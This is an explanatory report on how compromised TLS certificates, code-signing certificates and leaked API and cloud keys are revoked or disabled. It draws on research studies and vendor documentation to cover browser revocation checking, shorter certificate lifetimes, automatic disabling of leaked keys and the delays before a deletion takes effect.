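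A new certificate didn't always help, because some CAs failed to check for weak keys. In 16 cases a CA renewed a certificate with the same weak key, and in 8 more the owner moved to a different CA, which also accepted the key. Revocation seems to have been rare. VeriSign, a large CA, checked the predecessors of 366 certificates issued around the start of the survey and found that it had revoked fewer than 10% of those predecessors. Only three of the revoked certificates had weak keys. The researchers hadn't checked the keys of the unrevoked certificates, so they couldn't say how many more VeriSign should have revoked.

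Durumeric and colleagues found that owners patched Heartbleed faster than Debian's users had replaced their weak keys, but were slower to replace their certificates. The researchers suspect that owners felt less urgency because theft through Heartbleed was only possible, whereas the Debian keys were certainly compromised. If so, many owners were waiting for proof of theft that they could never get.

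### Whether owners do better now

Later studies cover different groups of owners, so their percentages can't establish a trend. The studies do show some of the same habits.

In *Trust Issue(r)s*, Cerenius, Kaller and colleagues (2024) studied certificates that were due to expire in March 2020. They compared the known revocation dates of 3,768 certificates with scans of the web and found that websites were still using 7.2% of them after revocation. Because the scans took place only every week or two and missed some servers, the researchers also estimated the share by assuming that each site used its old certificate until the new one became valid. This estimate was 24%.

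The figures were worse where the stated reason for revocation was a compromised key. Of those certificates, 15.2% were seen in use, and the estimate was 30.4%. A site that keeps using a revoked certificate may not know it was revoked, particularly if the CA started the revocation. Visitors may not complain either, because browsers often didn't check for revocation, according to Northeastern University's summary of later tests.

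Stronger evidence about stolen keys comes from *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026), a joint project by Google and GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed credentials. The researchers started with 945,560 private keys that people had published by accident, mostly on the code-sharing site GitHub. A leaked key doesn't show which website it belongs to, so they searched for the matching public keys in the public logs where CAs record the certificates they issue. They linked 42,690 leaked keys to certificates this way.

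In September 2025, 2,622 of those keys still had an unexpired certificate. The researchers found only 80 revocations, just three of which listed a compromised key as the reason. For about a fifth of the keys leaked on GitHub, the certificate's expiry date was at least two years after the leak. In more than a fifth of the cases they compared, the website had switched to a different certificate without revoking the old one, which was still valid, as happened after Heartbleed.

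These owners are not typical. They had all published a private key, and those who noticed the leak and revoked early are less likely to be in the sample. Many probably did not know that anything was wrong, whereas Heartbleed was in the news for weeks. The researchers notified them in more than 4,300 emails to 1,706 organisations and individuals, including 19 governments and a security company that runs a CA. By October the researchers had received 54 answers. Even among companies they were almost certain they had identified correctly, only 36% replied.

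Warnings have worked better for software flaws. In 2014 Durumeric and colleagues wrote to operators of servers still vulnerable to Heartbleed, who then patched at a rate 47% higher than a comparison group. Perhaps administrators know what to do with a patch but are less sure what to do about a leaked key. Some of the people who replied to Ferry and colleagues confused private keys with certificates.

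The researchers then went to the CAs. None would pass on its customers' contact details, but most offered to revoke the certificates themselves and to block the leaked keys from future use. The researchers submitted 2,193 certificates to nine CAs, with proof that they had the keys. In January 2026 they checked the original 2,622 again:

| Status in January 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 1,534 | 58% |
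| Revoked | 484 | 18.5% |
| Still valid | 84 | 3% |
| Not covered by the database | 520 | about 20% |

Contacting the CAs achieved far more than writing to the owners. Expiry appears to have removed three times as many certificates as revocation, but the database marks a certificate as expired even if a CA revoked it first, so the true number of revocations may be higher. The check also missed any new certificate an owner had since obtained for the same leaked key. At least 78 of the certificates outside the database were still valid.

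### What automation changes

In 2014, administrators usually had to request, install and revoke certificates by hand. Software now does much of this work, which makes short-lived certificates practical. Most of the leaked-key certificates that had expired by January 2026 came from Let's Encrypt, whose certificates lasted only 90 days.

Renewal software normally follows a timetable. Cerenius and colleagues studied how websites responded to Let's Encrypt's mass revocation in March 2020. Most of the affected sites in their data renewed at the usual time, after two-thirds of the certificate's life. They may have had little reason to hurry, because Let's Encrypt had mostly spared certificates it believed were still in use. A site whose key had been stolen would have followed the same timetable unless someone intervened.

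Suppose a thief copies the key of a 90-day certificate on day 10. The software replaces the certificate on day 60, but the old one stays valid until day 90, so the thief can use it for 80 days. If an administrator replaces the certificate on day 11 without revoking the old one, the thief still has those 80 days. Revoking it on day 11 could cut them to one, plus however long the revocation takes to reach browsers.

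The software may also keep the same key when it renews. Ferry and colleagues found one leaked key used in 4,614 certificates over three years. If a stolen key is reused this way, each renewal gives the thief another valid certificate, and revoking only the latest one doesn't help if the software then requests another for the same key. The signal that Let's Encrypt developed for early renewal solves the timing problem, but the CA has to know which certificates to send it for. After another Heartbleed, the CA would have to scan for vulnerable servers or tell everyone to renew.

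Zhang and colleagues recommended a single operation to replace a certificate and revoke the old one. This would prevent the most common mistake of 2014, provided that it also generated a new key and that every server had the new certificate before the old one stopped working. The researchers had seen many sites keep using an old certificate on some machines after replacing it on others.

When website owners leave certificate management to a hosting company, as Cloudflare's customers did, the company generates and keeps the private key. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) points out that the company may therefore still have a working certificate for a website after the site has moved to another provider. The new provider can issue a fresh certificate automatically, but that doesn't revoke the old one.

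## Making browsers and devices reject a revoked certificate

When a CA revokes a certificate, it only publishes a notice that the certificate is no longer valid. The certificate itself doesn't change, so a thief with the private key can keep posing as the site to any browser that doesn't get the notice. CAs and browser makers have tried several ways of delivering these notices.

### Revocation lists

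The oldest way to check for revocation is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which a certificate authority (CA) lists the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. A certificate normally contains the web address of its CRL. A browser can download the list, check the CA's signature and the date, and refuse the certificate if its serial number is listed. The CA can't tell from the download which site the person is visiting.

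Each revocation list gives the date the next one is due, and a program may rely on a saved copy until then. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, shows a Let's Encrypt list dated 22 April 2026, with the next due on 1 May. A program that saved this list could miss a new revocation for up to nine days.

The list had 1,562 entries, although a browser opening one website needs to check only one certificate. Some lists are far longer. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the list for the median certificate was 51 kilobytes and the largest list was 76 megabytes. A browser would have to finish downloading the list before it could safely open the page. According to APNIC, this delay is why browsers typically didn't use the lists.

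### Live queries and stapling

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the list with a query about a single certificate. The browser sends the serial number to the CA, which returns a signed answer, usually under a kilobyte, of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer may be out of date, because CAs can prepare answers in advance and browsers can save them. One answer that APNIC reproduces was valid for seven days.

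OCSP queries also slow browsing down. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by the Google engineer Adam Langley, reports that the median successful query took about 300 milliseconds and the average almost a second. The greater objection is privacy, because each query reveals to the CA which site a person at a particular IP address is about to visit. Browsers usually send the queries unencrypted, so anyone watching the connection can read them too.

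Stapling avoids both problems by having the website's server fetch the signed answer from the CA and send it with the certificate whenever a browser connects. The browser doesn't have to wait for the CA, and the CA learns nothing about the visitor.

A thief posing as the site runs a different server, however, and won't attach an answer that says "revoked". The thief can leave the answer out, or attach a "good" one from before the revocation until it expires. A certificate can carry an instruction called must-staple, which tells browsers to refuse the certificate if no answer is attached, but the thief can still use an old "good" answer for a few days. Few owners wanted must-staple, because a failure at the CA could then take their site offline, as Helme explains in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites an earlier study that judged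 CAs' OCSP servers too unreliable for must-staple.

### When the check gets no answer

A browser that sends an OCSP query and gets no reply must either accept the certificate (soft-fail) or refuse it (hard-fail). Most browsers that use OCSP soft-fail, according to *Managed TLS Under Migration*.

The usual example in favour of soft-fail is hotel Wi-Fi. A guest has to log in on the hotel's web page before they can reach anything else online, including the CA. A hard-fail browser couldn't check the login page's certificate, so it would refuse the page and the guest would never get online. Hard-fail would also let an outage at one CA cut off all its customers' websites, which would give attackers a reason to cause one. Such failures used to be common. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) cites a three-month study in which only 86.1% of the addresses for revocation lists were available.

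Soft-fail checks usually fail during an attack. To pose as a bank, a thief with the bank's key must also get between the customer and the real site, for example by controlling the Wi-Fi in a café. From there the thief can usually block the query to the CA, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker close to the bank's server might be unable to block customers' queries, but could probably obtain new certificates for the site instead.

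Langley concluded that Chrome should give up online checks. Liu and colleagues instead favoured hard-fail. They argued that angry customers would then press CAs to run more reliable servers, and that cached responses and extra servers could keep browsers working during an outage. Those measures might have dealt with outages, but a browser behind a hotel's login page still can't reach even a perfectly reliable CA.

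### Lists that browser makers send out

A browser avoids this choice if it already has the revocation data when it connects. Google collects revocations from CAs' lists and sends a selection, called a CRLSet, to every copy of Chrome. An attacker can block these updates too, but has to keep blocking them from the revocation until the attack, whereas an OCSP query only has to be blocked when the browser connects.

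To keep the CRLSet small, Langley proposed leaving out revocations made for administrative reasons, which he said were the vast majority. In 2015 Mozilla introduced OneCRL, a list it pushes to Firefox that covers the certificates of CAs themselves. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* explains that these are few enough for a complete list to stay short.

### What browsers did in 2015

Liu and colleagues measured how well these methods worked. They used 74 scans of the internet from October 2013 to March 2015, which contained about 5.1 million valid website certificates. For the last six months of that period, they downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day. By the end, more than 8% of the unexpired certificates had been on a list, mostly because of Heartbleed. Only about 3% of certificates were on servers that supported stapling.

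Researchers tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system on 244 test sites with different kinds of certificate, using their own CA, which they made the browsers trust. In some tests the certificate was revoked, and in others the revocation data was unavailable. With default settings, no combination both checked every certificate and refused those it couldn't check. Internet Explorer came closest. Firefox ignored revocation lists, and for ordinary certificates Chrome made few checks or none, depending on the operating system.

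None of the mobile browsers tested checked whether a certificate had been revoked. The two Android browsers requested a stapled revocation status but accepted the certificate even when the status was "revoked". Most of the mobile tests used simulators, but the simulators ran the full operating systems.

CRLSets didn't fill the gap because they contained only 41,105 of the 11.5 million revocations that Liu and colleagues had collected, or about one in 280. Even for the 1,000 most popular websites, only 41 of 392 revoked certificates ever appeared. Google quickly added the revocations it did include, 60% within a day and more than 90% within two days.

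The researchers describe a deadlock in which website owners saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and browser makers saw little point in checking because owners rarely revoked. These results are now out of date for Firefox, but less so for Chrome.

### How CRLite fits every revocation into a few megabytes

CRLite sends browsers a complete list of revoked certificates. Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues proposed it in *CRLite* (2017), and Mozilla built a version soon afterwards. By mid-2024 that version required about 26 megabytes of downloads every ten days, which is one reason Mozilla didn't turn it on for everyone. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) describes the smaller design that made it practical to do so.

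The design depends on knowing every certificate in advance. Mozilla compares the public logs of issued certificates with the revocation lists to determine which have been revoked. In November 2024 there were about 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones. The data sent to browsers only has to be correct for these certificates, so it doesn't need to list any serial numbers.

It works in two steps. A first filter flags every revoked certificate, but also flags some valid ones by mistake. With 6 bits of data for each revoked certificate, it makes this mistake for about 1 valid certificate in 2⁶, or 64. That is roughly 14 million false alarms. Mozilla can find them all beforehand by running every known certificate through the filter. It then adds a second filter with one bit for each of the 8 + 14 = 22 million flagged certificates, to separate the revoked ones from the false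 alarms. The approximate size is:

(8 million × 6 bits) + 22 million bits = 70 million bits, or about 8.8 megabytes

A plain list of 8 million revocations, at the 38 bytes per entry that Liu and colleagues measured, would take up about 300 megabytes.

Schanck reduced the size to 6.7 megabytes by treating each CA's certificates separately. Some CAs revoke far more of their certificates than others, and the data for a CA that has revoked none takes up hardly any space. In tests with an experimental version of Firefox, updates every six hours averaged 26.8 kilobytes. The data covered 93% of the certificates that users encountered, so the browser couldn't use it to check the other 7%.

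### What browsers do in 2026

All desktop copies of Firefox have used CRLite since version 137, released in 2025. The browser downloads an average of 300 kilobytes of revocation data a day, with updates every 12 hours, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. It looks up certificates on the user's own computer, so neither Mozilla nor the CA learns which sites the person visits. From version 142, Firefox stopped making OCSP queries for certificates for which the CA checks only control of the domain. Mozilla has also been bringing CRLite to Firefox for Android.

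Chrome still relies on CRLSets. The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets* describes them as mainly a way to block certificates quickly in an emergency, and secondarily as including some other revocations. Chrome doesn't normally check certificates online, though a company can turn on OCSP for its staff. Mozilla counted about 35,000 revocations in recent CRLSets, or 1% of the total, in a file twice the size of CRLite's daily download. Using a public tool, APNIC found only 1,081. Whichever count is right, most Chrome users have no protection from a typical stolen certificate until it expires.

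Like Chrome, whose underlying code it shares, Microsoft Edge uses CRLSets. It can also check revocation lists that Windows has already saved, according to text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022).

Google's selection is reasonable only if it can pick out the dangerous revocations. Mozilla argues that nobody can do this reliably, because about half of all revocations have no stated reason and the reasons that owners do give are often ambiguous. The study of leaked keys by Google and GitGuardian supports Mozilla's argument, since hardly any of the revocations it found had a compromised key as the stated reason.

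Safari's behaviour is less clear. APNIC reports that Safari makes OCSP queries and respects stapled answers. But in *Information on macOS tracking/updating of CRLs*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user reports that Safari on a fresh installation of macOS opened a test site with a revoked certificate. Chrome and Firefox usually blocked the same site. An Apple engineer declined to explain.

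OCSP queries are becoming less useful. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only in lists. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt didn't keep records of people's browsing, but a court could have forced it to. The service had also been handling about 340 billion queries a month. A program that can check only by OCSP can no longer learn that Let's Encrypt has revoked a certificate.

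### Letting certificates expire sooner

Browsers enforce expiry far more reliably than revocation, because the expiry date is in the certificate and they can check it without contacting anyone. This is one of the arguments in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which shortens the maximum life of website certificates in stages. Apple proposed the ballot, and all four browser makers that voted supported it, as did 25 CAs. Five CAs abstained.

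The old limit on certificate lifetimes was 398 days. It fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47-Day Certificate Era* (2025). Some certificates issued under the old limit will last into April 2027.

Since January 2026, any Let's Encrypt customer has been able to request a certificate that lasts 160 hours, just over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, says Let's Encrypt has no plan to make these the default because not everyone has fully automated renewal. Most of its certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026, and it intends to cut the maximum to 45 days by February 2028 (Let's Encrypt, *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*).

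If a thief copies a site's private key and browsers never receive notice of the revocation, the thief can use the key until the certificate expires. A key stolen on the day the certificate is issued stays usable for the certificate's full lifetime. If the theft is equally likely at any point in that lifetime, the key stays usable for half of it on average.

| Life of the certificate | Longest exposure | Average exposure |
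|---|---|---|
| One year | 365 days | 182.5 days |
| 47 days | 47 days | 23.5 days |
| 160 hours | 6.7 days | 3.3 days |

For a 47-day certificate, working revocation is still much better than waiting for expiry. If the CA takits full 24 hours and Firefox takes another 12 to download the update, the thief can no longer use the certificate against Firefox users about a day and a half after the CA receives proof of the theft. The gain is small for a six-day certificate, and Firefox doesn't check whether short-lived certificates have been revoked.

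APNIC doubts that a 45-day limit on certificate lifetimes improves security much, since attacks now take minutes or hours. The objection is fair if a thief uses a key the day it is stolen. The limit helps more with keys that lie unnoticed in public code. It also helps owners who can't easily revoke a certificate, such as those whose hosting company holds the key. In every case, the replacement certificate still needs a new key.

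### A thief who can obtain a new certificate

Short-lived certificates limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, but an intruder who has taken over the site's server or its domain records may be able to pass a CA's check of domain control and obtain a new certificate for a key that only the intruder has. Revoking the site's old certificate has no effect on the new one.

Choosing six-day certificates doesn't protect the owner from an intruder who can ask another CA for one that lasts 200 days, the current maximum. Only a limit that binds every CA, like the CA/Browser Forum's, also shortens the life of the intruder's certificate.

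The owner can look for unfamiliar certificates in the public logs and ask the issuing CAs to revoke them. But APNIC points out that a quick intruder could keep obtaining more, so the owner has to regain control of the server and the domain's records before revoking the certificates the intruder obtained.

The ballot also shortens how long a CA can reuse an earlier check of a domain instead of repeating it for each certificate. The limit was 398 days under the old rules and will be 10 days by March 2029. Under the old limit, an intruder who got into the owner's account at the CA might have obtained a certificate using a check the owner had passed months before.

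### What revoking a website's certificate achieves

When revocation works, it stops someone from posing as the site, but it does not remove an intruder from the site's server. A website's certificate proves to visitors that they have reached the right server. It isn't used when someone logs in to manage the machine.

Suppose an intruder uses an administrator's password to enter a bank's web server and copies the private key. If the bank revokes the certificate, customers' browsers may refuse a fake site that uses the stolen key. But the intruder can still log in to the real server with the password, read its data and copy the replacement key. To end that access, the bank has to revoke the password and close any other way in.

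### Client certificates

Some certificates grant access to a network or server. A laptop, a sensor or an employee can present a client certificate and prove that it holds the private key, instead of using a password. If an intruder has stolen the key, revoking the certificate can lock them out.

Revocation is easier to enforce when the organisation under attack runs the server that checks certificates than it is on the public web. The organisation can install the revocation list on that server itself and refuse anyone whose certificate it can't check. A thief who controls a café's Wi-Fi has no obvious way to block a download between that server and the organisation's CA.

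A server that relies on a revocation list must load the updated list before it can reject a newly revoked certificate. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a system that detects suspicious behaviour by internet-connected devices, automatically disconnects them, and has the CA revoke their certificates so that they can't log in again. The login server regularly downloads the CA's revocation list, but its software reads the list only when it starts. In tests, the server kept accepting revoked certificates even after reloading its settings, and stopped only after a full restart. The system now restarts the server after each new list.

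*Atlas* (2026), a design for devices from different manufacturers, uses CRLite's approach. It regularly publishes a compressed filter of revoked device certificates for each manufacturer. The servers that devices connect to keep a copy, so they can end a connection from a compromised device without contacting the CA.

### Code-signing certificates

Software makers use code-signing certificates to show who made a program and that nobody has altered it. Computers are less likely to block a signed program, so criminals steal these certificates or obtain them by fraud. Revoking a certificate is meant to make computers distrust the programs signed with it.

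A short certificate lifetime gives much less protection for signed programs, because a signature can stay valid after the certificate expires. A trusted timestamp can show that the maker signed the program while the certificate was valid, so the program keeps working. On Macs, app signatures stay valid indefinitely, though installer packages can expire, according to The Eclectic Light Company, a Mac website. This lets people keep using old software, but malware signed on a certificate's last day may also stay trusted for years.

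Revoking a code-signing certificate doesn't always invalidate signatures already made with it. A certificate authority can date the revocation from the time the key was stolen, so that programs the owner signed earlier keep working. If it chooses too late a date, programs the thief signed before that date keep working too. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* cites a measurement study that found several security problems with how these certificates are revoked.

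A revocation also takes time to reach computers. The Eclectic Light Company's *How does your Mac know when Apple revokes a developer certificate?* (2020) found a macOS task, initially set to run every three days, that appears to update a local list of revoked certificates.

In October 2025 Microsoft revoked more than 200 code-signing certificates that a criminal group called Vanilla Tempest had used. The group had signed fake Microsoft Teams installers that gave it remote access to victims' computers. SecurityWeek said the group would probably return with new certificates.

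The supply of certificates continued. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes Fox Tempest, a business that signed malware for Vanilla Tempest and other criminals, who paid thousands of dollars for the service. It obtained its certificates from Microsoft's signing service, very likely using the stolen identities of people in the United States and Canada. Each certificate lasted only 72 hours, but the group created more than a thousand, including some in February and March 2026, months after the earlier revocation.

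By May 2026 Microsoft had revoked over a thousand certificates that it attributed to Fox Tempest. Most must already have expired, since they were valid for only three days, but programs signed with them could still have looked trustworthy. Microsoft also shut down the group's website and disrupted the rented computers on which customers had their malware signed.

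## Disabling leaked API and cloud keys automatically

The company that issues an API key usually also runs the service that accepts it, so it can refuse the key as soon as it learns of a leak, whereas a certificate authority has to get news of a revocation to millions of browsers it doesn't control. Several large companies now disable keys automatically when someone publishes them by accident. Some leaked keys are disabled within seconds, but many others stay usable for years.

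### From a public file to a disabled key

If a developer publishes code containing an API key on GitHub and later deletes the key, it remains readable in the project's history because GitHub keeps the earlier commits (saved changes).

GitHub automatically scans public code for keys from companies that have joined its partner programme. It also scans comments, wikis and public packages on npm, a library of JavaScript software. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*, each company supplies a pattern that matches its keys. GitHub recommends that keys include a distinctive prefix, a long random string and a checksum, which is a few characters calculated from the rest of the key. A string with the wrong checksum can't be a real key, so verifying the checksum reduces false alarms.

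When GitHub finds a match, it sends the issuer the key and the web address where the key appeared. It signs the message so that the issuer can verify who sent it. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, the issuer then checks whether the key is valid and decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or contact the owner. GitHub advises issuers to treat every key it reports as compromised.

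GitHub (2021) said the whole process of automatically disabling leaked keys took "just a few seconds" for those issued by OpenAI, Adobe and RubyGems, a library of software for the Ruby programming language.

Some credentials have two parts, such as an identifier and a secret. GitHub alerts the issuer only if both parts are in the same file. This avoids false alarms, but a thief who finds the parts in two different files can still combine them.

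GitHub also issues its own credentials, and anyone who finds one can have it revoked without logging in. As with ACME for certificates, having the token is enough to authorize this. In March 2026 GitHub (2026) extended the service to more kinds of token, including some refresh tokens. GitHub's *Revocation* says the company notifies the owner. GitHub can't restore a revoked token, so the owner has to create a new one.

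GitHub accepts up to 1,000 tokens per request and 60 requests an hour, so a researcher who found a large collection of stolen tokens could have 60,000 revoked within an hour.

### What issuers do by default

Amazon Web Services restricts a leaked key but says it avoids disabling the key entirely because that could disrupt customers' systems. Google Cloud used to notify the owners of leaked service account keys, which let programs log in to its services. Since 16 June 2024 it has disabled these keys by default, a change announced in *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys* (Liu and Martucci, 2024). Customers who fear an outage can opt out, and Google may then disable a leaked key only if someone uses it in a way that harms Google Cloud.

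OpenAI disables keys it finds on the public internet or in app store apps. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* describes a similar response to keys that GitHub reports to the company.

| Credential | What triggers the response | What the issuer does by default |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | Someone submits it for revocation | Revokes it permanently and notifies the owner |
| AWS access key | AWS learns that it is public | Restricts it, notifies the owner and opens a support case |
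| Google Cloud service account key | Google finds it in public code or a similar place | Disables it and notifies the owner |
| OpenAI API key | OpenAI finds it on the public internet or in an app-store app | Disables it immediately |
| Anthropic API key | GitHub finds it in public code | Disables it and emails the owner |

Payment companies have also started to disable leaked keys automatically. Paddle revokes Paddle API keys that GitHub finds in public code, according to its *Automatic detection and disabling of exposed API keys*. A shop that uses Paddle might therefore lose its checkout before its managers start discussing the leak.

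### What AWS's quarantine still allows

AWS restricts a leaked key by attaching a quarantine policy to the user it belongs to. The policy, which AWS last edited in March 2026, forbids about 100 actions. It prevents the user from starting new virtual machines, which thieves often use to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. It also blocks creating users and keys, reading or deleting files in Amazon's main storage service, running AI models, and removing the quarantine.

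The key can still do anything it could do before that the list doesn't forbid. For example, the list doesn't cover reading from Amazon's database services or from the service where customers store their other passwords. A thief whose key has those permissions could therefore copy a customer database or collect more credentials.

The quarantine also doesn't stop a user from taking on a role, which is a set of permissions that can be used temporarily. If the key's owner could take on an administrator's role, the thief can too, and could then lift the quarantine. ThreatCluster's *AWS Security Makes an Inscrutable Choice* makes this criticism and also points out that the policy forbids reading the record of account activity but not switching the record off.

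*AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024) reports that AWS has widened the list in response to real attacks. Some customers add their own protection. The UK Ministry of Justice's *IAM Exposed Credential Detection and Response* describes an automatic response that starts as soon as AWS reports an exposed key.

AWS restricts a leaked key without revoking it, which was the middle option in the earlier example of the shop's payment key. But it applies the same restriction to every customer, without knowing how much an outage or a theft would harm each one. An owner whose key can read valuable data should probably disable it straight away.

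### How long leaked keys last

Many leaked keys never trigger an automatic response. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new passwords, keys and other secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Commits grew by 43%, so the increase probably reflects more code rather than greater carelessness.

AI coding tools may have contributed to these leaks. In 2025, 3.2% of commits labelled as co-written with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. These commits accounted for only 0.9% of the year's leaks, and by December their leak rate had fallen to about the human level.

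GitGuardian also retests credentials that it found in public commits and confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. If owners and issuers keep disabling the remaining credentials at that rate, about 9% a year, half of those that worked in January 2026 will still work in the early 2030s.

The sample includes only secrets that GitGuardian could test. It probably leaves out most keys that issuers disabled within seconds, because those would have failed the first test. The 64% is therefore a share of the keys that automation missed in 2022, and the share for all leaked keys must be lower. Some of the keys that still work may open only something worthless, such as an abandoned test account. GitGuardian sells tools for finding and fixing leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures. Even so, it found many keys that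 still worked four years after their owners published them, which is a clear failure.

Other leaked secrets are hard to test. A scanner has to try a key on the issuer's service to find out whether it works, and GitGuardian has seen keys from more than 1,270 providers, each of which needs its own test. A password for a company's own database has no outside provider that could check it. GitGuardian calculates that a company that fixed only the secrets it could confirm as valid would miss 46% of those GitGuardian rates as critical. The warning is sensible, because a failed or missing test doesn't prove that a secret is harmless.

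The problem of leaked secrets staying valid is older than AI coding tools. In 2019, Meli and colleagues found secrets in public GitHub code on a large scale. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), which summarises their study, reports that many of these secrets remained valid long after their owners published them.

*Keys on Doormats* (2026) examines working credentials that website owners had left in their pages. The researchers looked for each one in nine sets of saved web pages from different dates. The credentials stayed public for 12 months on average and five years in the longest case. Only about 10% disappeared in the first month. These figures show how long a credential stayed on the page, which may differ from how long it worked. An owner can revoke a key but leave it on the page, or remove it and forget to revoke it.

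### Why owners leave them active

Some owners of leaked keys don't know about the leak, but many have been warned. GitGuardian sent developers 2.5 million email alerts in 2025. GitGuardian argues that many owners do nothing because they are afraid of breaking something. The same key may be in several programs, in the system that builds them, and in a supplier's settings, and often nobody has a complete list of where it is used.

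Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through npm packages in late 2025, collected secrets from developers' computers and from the servers that build their software. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found at least 3,760 secrets that still worked. Each appeared in an average of about eight places on the same machine. An owner who revokes a key before replacing every copy will break whatever still uses the old one.

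Owners can make revoking keys easier by giving each program its own, as Anthropic recommends, because they then know what will stop working. Google Cloud advises creating the new key first, installing it everywhere, disabling the old one to check that nothing breaks, and only then deleting it. If something does break, the owner can switch the old key back on while they fix it. The thief still has access while the old key works, so an owner who follows this order has to work quickly.

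### Experiments with decoy keys

Thieves, and more recently some AI agents, can find keys in the same public places the scanners search. Researchers measure how fast thieves act by publishing decoy keys that open nothing valuable but record every attempt to use them.

Xebia's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials* describes a test of this kind. The author published an AWS key on GitHub whose only permission was to list the files in one storage area. The events that followed took less than two minutes:

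| Time after publication | Event |
|---|---|
| 67 seconds | AWS quarantines the user |
| 80 seconds | A stranger uses the key for the first time |
| 116 seconds | The owner receives AWS's warning email |

AWS restricted the key 13 seconds before the stranger tried it. If the stranger had tried it 20 seconds earlier, they would have had about 7 seconds of unrestricted use, which is long enough for a program to send many requests.

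An owner who relied on the email would have acted too late. If they had read it immediately and deleted the key five minutes later, 416 seconds after publication, the stranger would still have had the key for 416 − 80 = 336 seconds, or more than five and a half minutes. Few owners would react that quickly, especially at night.

Although AWS quarantined the key before an attacker could use it, a quarantined key still works for any action the quarantine policy doesn't deny. A single test also can't show how often AWS acts before an attacker does.

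A more recent experiment put decoy AWS keys on a server that resembled a company's AI system. CyberDesserts' *What happens to AWS credentials exposed on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports six cases over five days in May 2026 in which thieves tried the keys 30 to 105 seconds after collecting them. That speed shows that thieves have automated the work, though the times aren't directly comparable with Xebia's, which start at publication. GitHub doesn't scan servers like this one, so a real key there might stay active until the owner noticed the theft.

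### Keys that work after deletion

Disabling a key doesn't always stop it from working immediately. Large cloud providers keep copies of their access records on many servers, and a change takes time to reach them all. Until it does, some servers still accept the key.

*Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) measured this delay for the keys that programs use with services such as Google Maps. In each of ten trials, Leon deleted a key and kept sending three to five requests a second until every request failed. The keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

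Other credentials stopped working much sooner. Kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* also gives a figure for Entra, Microsoft's login service, from a single informal test.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Deleting a Google API key | 16 minutes (median) |
| Deleting a newer type of key for Gemini, Google's AI model | 1 minute |
| Disabling a Microsoft Entra account | 14 seconds |
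| Deleting a Google service account key | 5 seconds |
| Deleting an AWS access key | 4 seconds |

In Xebia's race, a four-second delay would have cut AWS's lead from 13 seconds to 9, while a 16-minute delay would have given the stranger almost 16 minutes of access. Even four seconds can be too long, because another researcher has shown that a deleted AWS key can still be used to create new credentials in that time. Defenders should therefore check for new credentials after deleting a key.

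The long delay for Google API keys seems avoidable, since Google's other keys stop working much faster. Google also told users on its website that a deleted key could no longer make requests, when it could keep working for up to 23 minutes. The company first declined to fix the delay, but reopened the report in May 2026 and gave it top priority. Leon advises owners to allow 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect and to watch for use of the key in the meantime.

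These slow keys are also often public. For years Google told developers that they could safely put them in web pages, where a key might only identify the site displaying a map. Truffle Security's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* reports that some of the same keys later gave access to Gemini. Anyone who copied one could then read files the owner had uploaded or use Gemini at the owner's expense, even if the owner had changed nothing on their website. Bitdefender reports that Google now blocks keys it knows have been leaked from accessing Gemini.

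### Temporary credentials that outlive the key

A thief can also use a stolen key to obtain temporary credentials, which may keep working after the key is deleted. On Google Cloud, a program can exchange a service account key for an access token that lasts up to an hour by default, or up to 12 hours if the owner allows it. Google Cloud says nobody can revoke these tokens.

Google's automatic response disables only the key, not access tokens already obtained with it. A thief who uses the key to get a token one second before it is disabled could therefore have access for an hour. To block the token, the owner has to disable or delete the service account, or add a rule that denies the account access. Disabling the account also stops every legitimate program that uses it. The owner then has to wait for the token to expire before re-enabling the account, because otherwise the thief could use the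 token again.

AWS's temporary credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, and deleting the original key isn't enough to stop them. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS checks a credential's permissions each time someone uses it. So an owner can stop most temporary credentials by removing the permissions of the user or role they belong to, though this may take a few minutes. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* warns that incident responders often disable a user's keys but keep the user and its permissions as evidence, which can leave an intruder with a working session.

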